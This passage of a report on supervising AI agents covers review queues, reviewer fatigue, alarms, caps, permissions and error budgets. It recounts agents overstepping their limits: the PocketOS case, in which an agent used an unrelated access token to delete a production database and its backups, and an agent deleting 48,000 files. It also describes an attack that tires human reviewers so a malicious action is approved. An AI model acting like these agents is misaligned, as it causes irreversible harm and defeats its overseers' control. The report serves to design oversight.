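where capacity is the number of reviews the whole team can do in an hour, and P(wait) is the chance that all the reviewers are busy when an action arrives. These are the results for 10-minute reviews at 80% utilisation, if the reviewers share one queue:

| Reviewers | Actions an hour | Average wait | Actions that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 40 minutes | 65% |
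| 2 | 9.6 | 18 minutes | 48% |
| 5 | 24 | 5½ minutes | 20% |
| 10 | 48 | 2 minutes | 6% |

A large team helps because a reviewer is more likely to be free, but waits can still become long if the number of escalations grows. If the team of five received 28.5 actions an hour instead of 24, utilisation would rise to 95% and the average wait to 35 minutes. A company therefore needs to consider how many reviewers to employ when it decides which actions need approval.

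Besanson argues that human approval is ineffective if the average wait for a decision is longer than the time in which somebody can still reverse the action cheaply. In Besanson's example, an agent must get approval for purchase orders of 50,000 euros or more, and the system refuses an order if no decision arrives within 600 seconds. A company whose waits are too long can hire more reviewers, escalate fewer actions, or block that type of action.

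The average wait can be well within the deadline even when many orders expire. With five reviewers, orders wait 5½ minutes on average against a deadline of 10 minutes, but a fifth of them would expire before anyone looked at them. If reviews average 10 minutes and vary as the formula assumes, 37% take longer than 10 minutes, so that share of orders would expire even if a reviewer were always free. To meet such a deadline reliably, a company needs short reviews with little variation, as well as a short queue.

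More variable review times also lengthen the wait for a team. *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning groups of processors for serving language models, multiplies the wait by the same factor of (1 + cₛ²)/2. With a cₛ² of 4, work sent to a team of five human reviewers would wait about 14 minutes on average.

Hiring may not keep up with review work that grows by a constant percentage each year. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. The argument concerns institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work. A company, however, controls how many agents it runs and can stop adding them when its reviewers can't take on more work.

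### Tired reviewers

The formulas so far assume that a reviewer's hundredth check of the day is as good as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

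The reviewer catches every dangerous action (one that needs approval or blocking) until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the threshold and found the share of actions to escalate that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
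|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can lower safety, because each harmless action uses up attention the reviewer needs for a later, dangerous one. Dangerous actions go through without review if the system escalates too little, and they also go through if it escalates too much, because the reviewer is then too tired to notice them.

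Escalating fewer actions helps only if the risk scores are informative. If the system instead picked 64% of the actions at random, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews, seeing the actions in random order, would catch about 34 of the 83 dangerous ones, compared with about 40 when reviewing everything. The reviewer would be less tired on average, but too many dangerous actions would never be reviewed. A company that can't reliably tell which actions are dangerous therefore can't make its agents safer just by asking for fewer approvals.

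An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates 26%, the attack always fails with fewer than about 100. With 250, the attack has about an 80% chance of success under either policy.

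Turan stresses that these are modelling results. The shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption, the simulated reviewer never takes a break, and all the results come from the same 125 actions. The labels are also debatable. When a language model labelled the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

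Reports from users suggest that they experience approval fatigue, but don't show how quickly it sets in. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of the incidents. Some users had turned off the prompts rather than answer hundreds in a session. In another 31 incidents, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These figures can't measure how much riskier automatic approval is, because the reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

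A high approval rate is also poor evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list as a safety concern that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. A company could test whether its reviewers have reached that point by planting known errors among the actions they review and comparing how many they catch early and late in the day.

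### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study people supervising robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. A simple estimate is

fan-out = 1 + (time a machine works unattended)/(time it then needs from the person).

If an agent works for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a person's attention, the fan-out is 5. While the person attends to one agent, the other four are working.

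This works perfectly only if both times are constant. If both vary with a squared coefficient of variation of 1, an agent that needs attention waits 12 minutes on average, and the person is busy only 80% of the time. The wait is shorter than the 40 minutes in the earlier table because a waiting agent doesn't create new work. With eight agents instead of five, the person handles 5.8 requests an hour instead of 4.8, but the average wait rises to 33 minutes.

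Switching between agents also takes time. If the person needs another five minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.7. Experience at OpenAI roughly matches these numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reports that developers there could hardly run more than three to five Codex sessions at once before constant switching hurt their productivity. frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, by the engineer who created OpenAI's tool for managing these agents, says even the smartest engineers lost track of parallel sessions after working on half a dozen tasks for hours.

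That tool, Symphony, gives each task on a team's list to a separate agent, which works until the task is done. The Decoder reports that some teams accepted six times as many code changes in the first three weeks, according to OpenAI. The figure doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed those changes.

Some people already run more agents than this. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* says that by June 2026 the top 1% of its own daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to seven or eight agents running for eight hours. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several agents at once. These accounts show what people find manageable, but not whether it is safe, because none of them measures how many errors people miss.

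Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, build on research about operators who assist several robots. In their model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can ask the person or search old records, and keep working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. They find that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can carry on while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Adding another task can reverse the order of two others, so no method that ranks each agent separately is always best.

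The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 small simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking a person for help. Its advantage over a method that considers each agent separately grew from 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48. This advantage came mainly from having agents search more and ask less, since a successful search also frees the person to help another agent.

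Further tests of the method used real language models to make purchasing decisions, with a script that always gave the right answer in place of the person. When this simulated person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the method reduced costs by an average of 11% compared with treating each agent separately. That average comes from only ten groups of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them. When the simulated person was always available and searching was still expensive, the method saved nothing.

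### Letting urgent cases jump the queue

Reviewing urgent actions first can keep their wait short even when the average wait is long, but the other actions then wait longer. Suppose a fifth of the actions are urgent and the reviewer always takes those next, without interrupting a review in progress. At 80% utilisation, with reviews averaging 10 minutes and a cₛ² of 1, urgent actions wait 9½ minutes on average and the rest wait 48. The overall average is still 40 minutes. If half of the actions are urgent, they wait 13 minutes and the others wait 67.

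Priority therefore works well if few actions are urgent, but it doesn't remove the effect of variable reviews. With a cₛ² of 4, urgent actions in the first example wait 24 minutes, because they often arrive during a long review. The company also has to know in advance which actions are urgent. Urgent payments usually have a due date, but a dangerous action by an unpredictable agent may look like any other.

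Taking the shortest reviews first reduces the average wait. In *Clairvoyant*, Sundaresan (2026) tried this with requests to a language model that handles one at a time. The typical delay for short requests fell by 70% to 76% when many requests arrived together, but only by 17% under a steady load. Long requests could wait forever if short ones kept arriving, so Sundaresan moved to the front any request that had waited too long. Such a limit on waiting is more important in human review, where the longest cases may also be the most dangerous.

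Another option is to give long cases their own reviewers. Chen and colleagues simulated 24 processors that were only 30% busy but still missed their response-time target, because some requests took up to five minutes and held up the rest. The standard formula had wrongly predicted that they would meet it. Adding one processor and handling long requests in a separate group cut the 99th percentile wait for the start of a reply from 1,052 milliseconds to 17 for short requests and 147 for long ones. People differ from processors, but a short approval stuck behind an hour-long review is delayed in the same way.

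### Using AI to review AI

The more serious objection is that other AI systems can do the reviewing, so humans would no longer be the bottleneck. Coding tools already do some of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Anthropic introduced Claude Code's Auto Mode partly to reduce approval fatigue.

AI reviewers can shorten the queue, but by less than the share of actions they handle would suggest. Suppose 70% of actions are routine and take a person 4 minutes each, while the other 30% take 24 minutes, for an average of 10 minutes. An AI reviewer that clears all the routine actions cuts the person's workload by only 28%. The person is then busy 58% of the time instead of 80%, and the average wait falls from 37 minutes to 16. If the company then adds agents until the person is 80% busy again, the wait rises to 48 minutes, longer than it was without the AI reviewer.

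AI reviewers also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also share its consistent errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, so showing the AI reviewer's verdict to a person only partly solves this problem.

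Naito argues that an AI reviewer is fallible and needs verification, so a person who relies on an unverified one is approving work that nobody has reviewed. But a person can verify the AI reviewer without repeating every review. If a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen actions that the AI reviewer cleared and finds no mistakes, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of cleared actions are wrong. At 4 minutes each, this takes 20 hours, however many actions the AI reviewer handles. The clerk would have to repeat the check after each update, and the sample is far too small to rule out rare disasters.

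## Alarms and hard limits during a run

People can't watch every run, so companies automate part of the supervision. Software can compare each run with the agent's normal behaviour and alert a person when something looks wrong, but this works only if normal runs resemble each other. The company can also set hard limits that no run may exceed, which work however much normal runs vary.

### How variation causes false alarms

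Suppose an alarm goes off when a run uses 2.5 times the median number of tokens. Under the lognormal model, the distance from the median to this threshold, in standard deviations, is

ln(2.5)/ln(g),

where g is the geometric standard deviation. With Smékal's typical spread of 1.34, the threshold is 3.1 standard deviations out, and about 0.1% of normal runs exceed it. With a spread of 2, it is only 1.3 standard deviations out, and 9% of normal runs exceed it.

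The table shows what this means for a company with 10,000 runs a day, if 20 of them are stuck and all 20 set off the alarm:

| | Spread of 1.34 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 9 | 930 |
| Time to check all alarms, at 10 minutes each | 5 hours | 158 hours |
| Share of alarms that are real | 69% | 2% |

The formula doesn't include the agent's success rate, so an agent that gets 99.9% of its invoices right will still cause 930 false alarms a day if its token use has a spread of 2.

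The company could raise the threshold, but then it would notice stuck runs later. To get back to nine false alarms a day with a spread of 2, it would have to set the threshold at almost nine times the median. If a normal run takes 10 minutes and uses tokens at a steady rate, the alarm for a stuck run would then come after nearly an hour and a half instead of 25 minutes.

Some of the spread comes from mixing different kinds of task. Smékal's figure of 1.34 is for identical runs. If the task medians also have a spread of 2, a single alarm threshold for all tasks must allow for a combined spread of about 2.1. A separate threshold for each kind of task brings this back towards 1.34.

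The agent's design also affects the spread. In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) timed ten systems that store information for an agent and retrieve it later. In simple systems that always search in the same way, the 95th percentile of answer time was about 1.3 times the median. In Letta, where the model decides when to search, it was 3.9 times the median. If these times are lognormal, an alarm set at 2.5 times a system's median would almost never go off on normal questions in the simple systems, but would go off on about 13% of them in Letta.

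Besanson argues that designers should state each alarm's threshold in the system's specification and choose it based on how much harm a missed case would do. Where a violation is unacceptable, the company should tolerate many false alarms.

### When normal behaviour changes

An alarm compares new runs with old ones, but normal behaviour can change over time, which engineers call drift. A new version of the model may write longer plans, or a large supplier may switch to a longer invoice. If the median rises by 30% and the threshold does not change, false alarms rise from 9 to about 130 a day with a spread of 1.34, and from 930 to about 1,700 with a spread of 2.

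Averaging several runs makes drift easier to detect. For a 30% rise to stand out by three standard deviations, the company has to average the logarithms of about 11 runs if the spread is 1.34, or about 63 if it is 2. At 10,000 runs a day, collecting either number takes minutes. At ten runs a week, collecting 11 takes about a week and collecting 63 takes more than six weeks.

The company could instead recalculate the median every week, but an alarm that keeps adjusting will miss a slow change. If token use rises by 2% a week, it nearly triples in a year without ever looking unusual. The company therefore also needs a fixed reference from a period when somebody checked the agent's work.

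Some teams avoid drift by not updating the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 case studies and a survey covering 86 deployed systems, reports that new models can break workflows built around old ones. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones.

### Mistakes that look normal

A steady agent can go wrong without doing anything unusual. Agent A takes about as much time and about as many tokens to enter foreign invoices wrongly as it does to enter the others correctly. If the company measured normal behaviour while A was making this mistake, the alarm treats the mistake as normal.

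An agent can also do serious damage well before its run becomes unusually long. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An alarm set at 25 minutes would have gone off far too late. An alarm for unusual actions could have reacted to the first deletion, but to save the files it would have had to stop the command before it ran.

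Stopping a run by hand has the same weakness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it examined, and five offered a way to watch critical actions live. A person can use these controls to end a run that has been repeating the same steps for an hour, but can hardly stop a single command in time.

### Limits the model can't ignore

An agent may not follow a limit written into its prompt. Besanson ranks four places to put a limit, from weakest to strongest: the prompt, the code that directs the agent, the tools, and systems outside the agent, such as a bank's payment controls. An agent may find a way around the code that directs it, but it can't use a tool to do something the tool blocks.

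Besanson also shows why a penalty can't replace a limit. Suppose a forbidden shortcut usually gains G but has a probability ε of causing a violation, with a penalty of M. An agent that maximises its expected reward will take the shortcut whenever

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, or ε < G/(G + M).

An agent that weighs expected gain against expected penalty will take a shortcut worth $100, despite a $1 million penalty for a violation, if the chance of a violation is below about 1 in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Language models may not weigh risks this way, but a tool that refuses the action works whether or not they do.

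The check should be ordinary code wherever possible. Besanson warns that asking another language model whether an action is acceptable adds delay and brings back the kind of variation the limit was meant to contain.

### Caps on steps, time and spending

A cap stops a run after a fixed number of steps, minutes, tokens or dollars. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, unnoticed until a bill for $47,000 arrived. At that average rate, a $500 cap would have ended the loop in under three hours.

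Ye and Tan compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all of them can limit steps and running time. They propose going further, with a formal contract for each task that specifies the inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resource budgets, duration, success criteria and stopping conditions. The harness tracks resource use and ends the run when any budget runs out.

Even then, token use can exceed the cap. The harness usually receives a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not interrupt the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the harness stopped it. If the harness checks after every call, the excess can't be larger than one call. A company with a strict budget should therefore leave room between the cap and the budget for the largest possible call, which usually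 comes late in a run.

Caps on individual agents also don't limit what a group can spend. If an agent with a $5 cap can start ten helpers with the same cap, and each of those can start ten more, the group can spend $555. Ye and Tan avoid this by taking the helpers' budgets out of the parent's. In 50 trials, the budgets handed out never exceeded the total. But this rule limits only what agents receive, not what they use, and the agent that used 56,000 tokens was in one of these trials.

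Agents need caps even when engineers have measured their running times. Omri and colleagues note that some processes stop at a point fixed by the program, while others run until the model ends them. Engineers can time the first kind and plan for the worst case. For the second kind, tests show only how long the model took on the tested inputs, and a new input could trigger many more steps. The researchers had to add caps to their own experiments with Letta because small models would otherwise make hundreds of duplicate calls to the memory tool.

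Caps limit waste much better than they limit harm, since deleting a database takes only one cheap step.

### How a cap turns long runs into failures

If a company replaces the alarm at 2.5 times the median with a cap, every false alarm becomes a failed run. Suppose two agents would each succeed on 95% of runs, whatever their length, if allowed to finish. With the cap, the agent with a spread of 1.34 still succeeds on almost 95%, but the agent with a spread of 2 succeeds on only 86%. The cap makes variation in run length reduce average capability, even though neither agent has become worse at the task.

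Ye and Tan tested this trade-off on 50 logic puzzles. With no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, the model solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. If every timeout counted as a failure, timeouts caused 13 of the 15 failures under the shorter limit and 5 of the 7 under the longer one.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, simulated lowering the cap on the number of rounds in a debate between models. After each round, another model scores how closely the debaters' answers agree. The debate ends when the scores give strong enough evidence either way, or when it reaches the cap. With a cap of eight rounds, at most 1% of simulated debates reached the cap without a decision. The share rose to about 3% with a cap of six and about 8% with a cap of four. The 3% may be too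 high, because Morandi also reports that 99% of debates needed no more than six rounds. At 10,000 debates a day, lowering the cap from eight to six would raise the number cut off from at most 100 to about 300.

The cap mostly cuts off hard cases. In the same simulation with the original cap of eight, 14.2% of hard questions reached the cap and no easy ones did. A company that looks only at the overall share cut off could miss this and conclude that its cap is harmless, even though the hard cases most need the extra time.

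The simulation was badly wrong about one set of real debates, in which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed multiple-choice questions. Of these debates, 99.5% reached the cap of eight rounds, and without it they could have gone on much longer. The models agreed about equally closely whether their shared answer was right or wrong, so the scores gave the test no basis for a decision. The debates cost about twice as much as always stopping after five rounds, with no clear gain in accuracy.

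In their main experiment, Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review solutions to 70 programming problems, with and without a contract. They report a large gain in predictability with the contract, which reduced average token use by 90% and the variance by a factor of 525. But variance is measured in squared tokens, so cutting every run to a tenth of its length would alone reduce it by a factor of 100. The coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the average, fell much less, from 2.1 to 0.9.

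The hard limits also probably didn't produce most of that saving. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens, but the average run used 3,461. The agents knew their remaining budget and made half as many calls, each with about a fifth as many tokens. Awareness of the budget probably explains much of the saving, though Ye and Tan note that models often exceed tight budgets stated in a prompt. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, or from 42 problems to 37. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few problems the true loss could be from zero to about 16 percentage points.

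A debate that reaches its cap can still return the best answer so far, but an agent stopped partway through a change may leave it incomplete. If an invoice agent stops after paying a supplier but before marking the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it again. The harness can reduce this risk by warning the agent before the cap, for example at 80% of the budget, so that it can finish or undo the current operation. The harness should also treat the payment and the record update as a single operation that it never interrupts.

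### Permissions and the PocketOS deletion

Permissions determine which files, systems and accounts an agent can change, so they can limit the damage from a run, even one that lasts only a few seconds.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, to fix the mismatch. Aquino (2026) interviewed PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

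The agent searched for a way to do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a command that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane watched it happen, then began to receive messages that customers' systems were failing.

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. Railway later restored the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate backups in case of disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

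The damage was severe because the token gave access to everything in the account and Railway carried out the deletion at once. The agent's average performance had little to do with it. Crane was using one of the strongest coding models of the time and had written safety rules into the project's configuration. With a token restricted to the test environment, the same bad decision could not have affected the production database. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind to choose.

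The case also shows how permission limits can fail. PocketOS had given the agent a task in a test environment, but the agent could read a file containing a much more powerful token. An overseer who reviewed only the tools meant for the task would have missed the danger. The limit has to cover everything the agent can reach, including passwords and tokens left in files.

*Measuring Agents in Production* describes several ways teams restrict agents' permissions. One agent investigates technical incidents and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Some agents can use only a simplified set of commands that hides the details of the production system. Others have the same permissions as the employee they work for. This last rule is weaker than it sounds, because employees often have permissions they would use only after careful thought.

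Permissions don't prevent an agent from making mistakes with the actions it is allowed to take. An agent allowed to pay up to $10,000 per invoice could still lose $10 million in a week with 1,000 invoices, so the company also needs a limit on the weekly total. An agent with read-only access to customer records could still reveal them if it can also send messages.

### Fixed workflows

A company can fix the order of the main steps in ordinary code and use the model only within each step. For invoices, the code could always open the invoice, look up the supplier, check the total and then pay. This would stop the model from skipping the check, though it could still misread the total.

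In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 16 of the 20 case studies used such workflows. One agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. These figures date from 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer, so companies may have loosened their limits. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) still found a similar pattern in interviews. Four companies gave agents bounded tasks, such as analysing faults, where people or tests could check the results before the results were used.

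A fixed workflow limits the number and order of steps, but it doesn't control the quality of the work in each one. It fails when a case doesn't fit the designer's plan, for example when an invoice combines a refund with a new charge. The code then has to pass the case to a person or force it through steps that don't suit it.

Losing flexibility doesn't always make the results worse. The most accurate memory system in Omri and colleagues' comparison was BM25, an old keyword search method that does the same thing every time. It averaged 55.8% across all the tests. The researchers caution that many of the tests reward exact word matches, and that BM25's advantage shrinks or disappears on harder types of question.

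### Refusing an action when nobody answers

When an action needs approval and no reviewer responds in time, the system has to either allow or refuse it. Besanson argues for refusal. If the system allowed unanswered actions, they would go ahead unreviewed whenever the reviewers were overloaded. Refusing them guarantees that no action on the approval list takes place without a reviewer's decision.

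The rule doesn't restrict actions that aren't on the list. If purchase orders of 50,000 euros or more need approval, as in Besanson's example, an agent can still place two orders of 30,000 euros without asking anyone. Choosing what goes on the list is therefore as important as deciding what happens when time runs out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that some coding agents ask before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

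*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval only when they detect a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Code can check for the first two. Low confidence is a poor trigger on its own because agents are often overconfident.

Refusal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. An unpaid invoice can usually wait until Monday, but an agent that protects a network may need to block an attack at once. For such cases, the company can approve a small set of reversible emergency actions in advance.

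In Besanson's design, a timeout ends the run, while an explicit refusal sends the agent back to plan another action. The new action has to pass the same checks, because otherwise the agent might respond to a refusal by trying a different route to the same result. Any action that a reviewer has changed has to pass them too.

### Reversible actions and checkpoints

Some actions can be made reversible, so that a mistake does only temporary harm. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but commands sent directly by programs, such as the one the PocketOS agent used, took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those commands.

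An undo function therefore has to cover every route to the action, and it has to still work after the mistake. PocketOS's own backups were in the same volume as the database, so one command removed both. Similarly, an agent that can empty the recycle bin can prevent deleted files from being restored from it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work that a person or the harness can return to. Checkpoints reduce the work lost to caps, because a run that hits its limit can resume from the last checkpoint instead of starting again. If the harness saves every ten minutes, stopping a run at a random moment loses five minutes of work on average. But a checkpoint restores only what was saved in it. If the agent has paid a supplier since a checkpoint, returning to that checkpoint removes the payment from the company's records without bringing back the money, and the agent may then pay again.

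Some actions that can't be undone can still be delayed. The harness can hold payments for a day and emails for an hour, which gives an overseer time to respond to an alarm. The delay helps only if somebody finds the mistake before the action goes through. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false murder tip, and an overseer with 930 false alarms a day may not get to the real ones within 48 hours.

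## Deciding whether an agent may be deployed

Hard limits and alarms reduce the harm an agent can do, but somebody still has to decide whether it may work on real cases and when to withdraw it. Operators of large web services face a similar decision every time they release new software, and many base it on a number everyone accepted in advance.

### Error budgets

In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running services, engineers choose something to measure, such as the share of requests that succeed, and set a target for it, called a service-level objective. The error budget is 1 minus the target. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that receives a million requests in four weeks, for which a 99.9% target leaves a budget of 1,000 errors.

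Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the budget settles a conflict between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want few changes because every release is risky. Releases continue as long as some of the budget remains. Google doesn't aim for 100% reliability, because each further improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and people whose phones work 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one.

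An agent's operating envelope is the declared set of limits on actions, time, spending and permissions within which it may work unattended. If 99.5% of runs must stay inside the envelope, an agent with 10,000 runs a month has a monthly budget of 50 departures. A run counts as a departure if it reaches its time cap, or if the agent tries to pay more than its limit. The attempted payment counts even if the payment system refuses it, because the attempt is evidence about the agent's behaviour.

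An agent that only just meets the objective will often exceed its budget. If 0.5% of its runs are departures and they occur independently, it will average 50 departures a month, with a standard deviation of 7, and exceed the budget of 50 in 46% of months. To stay within the budget in 95% of months, the agent needs a true departure rate of about 0.4%.

### What happens when the budget is spent

Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks stops all changes except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. This makes sense for Google because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. Even so, Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a last resort. A related Google Cloud post sets out earlier steps, in which automatic alerts warn the reliability engineers, who then ask the developers for help.

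A freeze also helps with an agent if the company caused the departures by changing the prompt or the model. But an agent can overspend without these changes, for example because customers start asking about a new product. The company then has to reduce the agent's autonomy by lowering its spending limit or sending those requests to a person.

Thurgood's policy also requires an investigation if one incident uses more than 20% of the budget. For the agent, that would be more than ten departures with the same cause in a month. Consistent errors soon trigger this rule, and the company can often fix them by rerouting one kind of request. Random errors may never trigger it, so the company would have to reduce the agent's autonomy on all requests.

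A budget counts all departures equally, which is wrong for severe ones. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down. Severe violations by an agent should likewise have no budget, so that the first one stops the agent even if it has used none of its 50 allowed departures. This rule sets the response to a severe violation and doesn't mean that the rate of severe violations is zero.

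The company also has to be able to stop the agent. Google notes that error budgets work only if the reliability engineers have the authority to halt releases. An agent's overseers need the same authority, and somebody to take over the work. Handling 10,000 requests a month at 10 minutes each would occupy more than ten full-time clerks. A company that no longer employs them will be tempted to keep a faulty agent running, unless it has a fallback such as an earlier version that worked.

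### A specification for a refund agent

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The following specification includes all three for an imaginary online shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Another shop might reasonably choose different numbers.

The agent may read the orders of the customer who is asking, refuse a refund, or return up to $200 to the card the customer used. It passes all other requests, and any it is unsure about, to two human reviewers. It may pay out at most $12,000 a day, and each run ends after 15 minutes or $2 of computing cost. The payment system and the harness enforce these limits, so testers can check them by trying to break each one.

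A violation is severe if the agent pays the wrong person, pays more than the price of the order, changes an unrelated record, or discloses one customer's data to another.

| Quantity | Requirement | Smallest test that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided correctly on all five of five runs | At least 95% | 60 requests, 300 runs |
| Runs inside the envelope | At least 99.5% | 600 runs |
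| Running time, 95th percentile | At most 3 minutes | 60 runs |
| Running time, 99th percentile | At most 8 minutes | 300 runs |
| Cost of a run, 95th percentile | At most 40 cents | 60 runs |
| Cost of a run, 99th percentile | At most $1 | 300 runs |
| Reviewers' utilisation | At most 70% | 400 reviews |
| Severe violations | 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 before deployment, none tolerated afterwards | 30,000 runs |

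Each requirement except utilisation limits how often some kind of bad result may occur, so the rule of three gives the smallest test size. For example, the 95th percentile is at most 3 minutes if no more than 5% of runs take longer, and 3/0.05 = 60 runs that all finish within 3 minutes would show this with 95% confidence.

The smallest tests reject many good agents because they allow no bad results. An agent with half the permitted rate of bad results would pass any one of these tests only about 22% of the time. Larger tests can allow some bad results. In a test of 1,000 runs, the shop could accept up to 38 that take longer than 3 minutes, and the same agent would pass more than 99% of the time.

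Testing for severe violations determines the size of the whole programme because it needs the most runs. The shop runs the agent on 30,000 past requests in a copy of its systems, with another model playing the customer. These runs also provide the figures for the envelope, time and cost. The shop then runs 400 other requests five times each, and the agent passes if it makes a wrong decision on no more than 12 of them. At 20 cents a run, the 32,000 runs cost $6,400. Ordinary code can check most of the runs for severe violations, but people have to work out the right decision for each of the 400 requests.

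The requirements must also be consistent with each other. The caps on time and cost must be well above the 99th percentiles, because if 1% of runs reached a cap, those runs alone would be twice the error budget. The two reviewers together work 320 hours a month, so at 70% utilisation they can do about 1,340 ten-minute reviews, enough for 13% of all requests. Requests then wait about 10 minutes on average, if they arrive at random during working hours. Timing 400 reviews gives the utilisation to within about 7 percentage points, if review times have a coefficient of variation of 1.

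The limit on utilisation also stops an agent from getting a perfect score by escalating every request. That would otherwise be possible if, as Pan and colleagues sensibly propose, a system is counted as successful when it recognises that it can't support a conclusion and passes the case to a person.

Agents that meet the 95% requirement for repeated runs can make very different numbers of mistakes. If an agent's errors are random, it is right about 99% of the time and makes about 100 wrong decisions a month. If it always fails on the same 5% of requests, it makes 500. With random errors, two customers with identical claims may get different answers. Princeton University warns that this creates legal liability, and cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

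Even after 30,000 clean runs, the agent could still commit a severe violation about once a month, and longer testing can't realistically give much more assurance. The shop should instead remove opportunities for violations, for example with a tool that opens only the current customer's orders and a payment system that refuses any card except that customer's.

### When to test again

The shop should repeat the whole programme for each new version of the model. After a change to the prompt, the refund policy or a tool, it should repeat at least the 2,000 runs on the 400 requests, and any other tests whose results the change could affect. It should also retest after a severe violation, after exceeding the error budget, and when a new type of request appears. Princeton University recommends retesting at regular intervals as well, because providers update their models often.

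Google's engineers also try each new release on a small part of the workload first, which they call canarying. If the shop sends 5% of its requests, or 500 a month, to the new version, it should expect two or three departures at a rate of 0.5%. A rise to 2% would produce about ten, which would probably stand out. A rise to 0.7% would add only one, so a canary release does not reveal small deteriorations.

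### Stricter requirements for more autonomy

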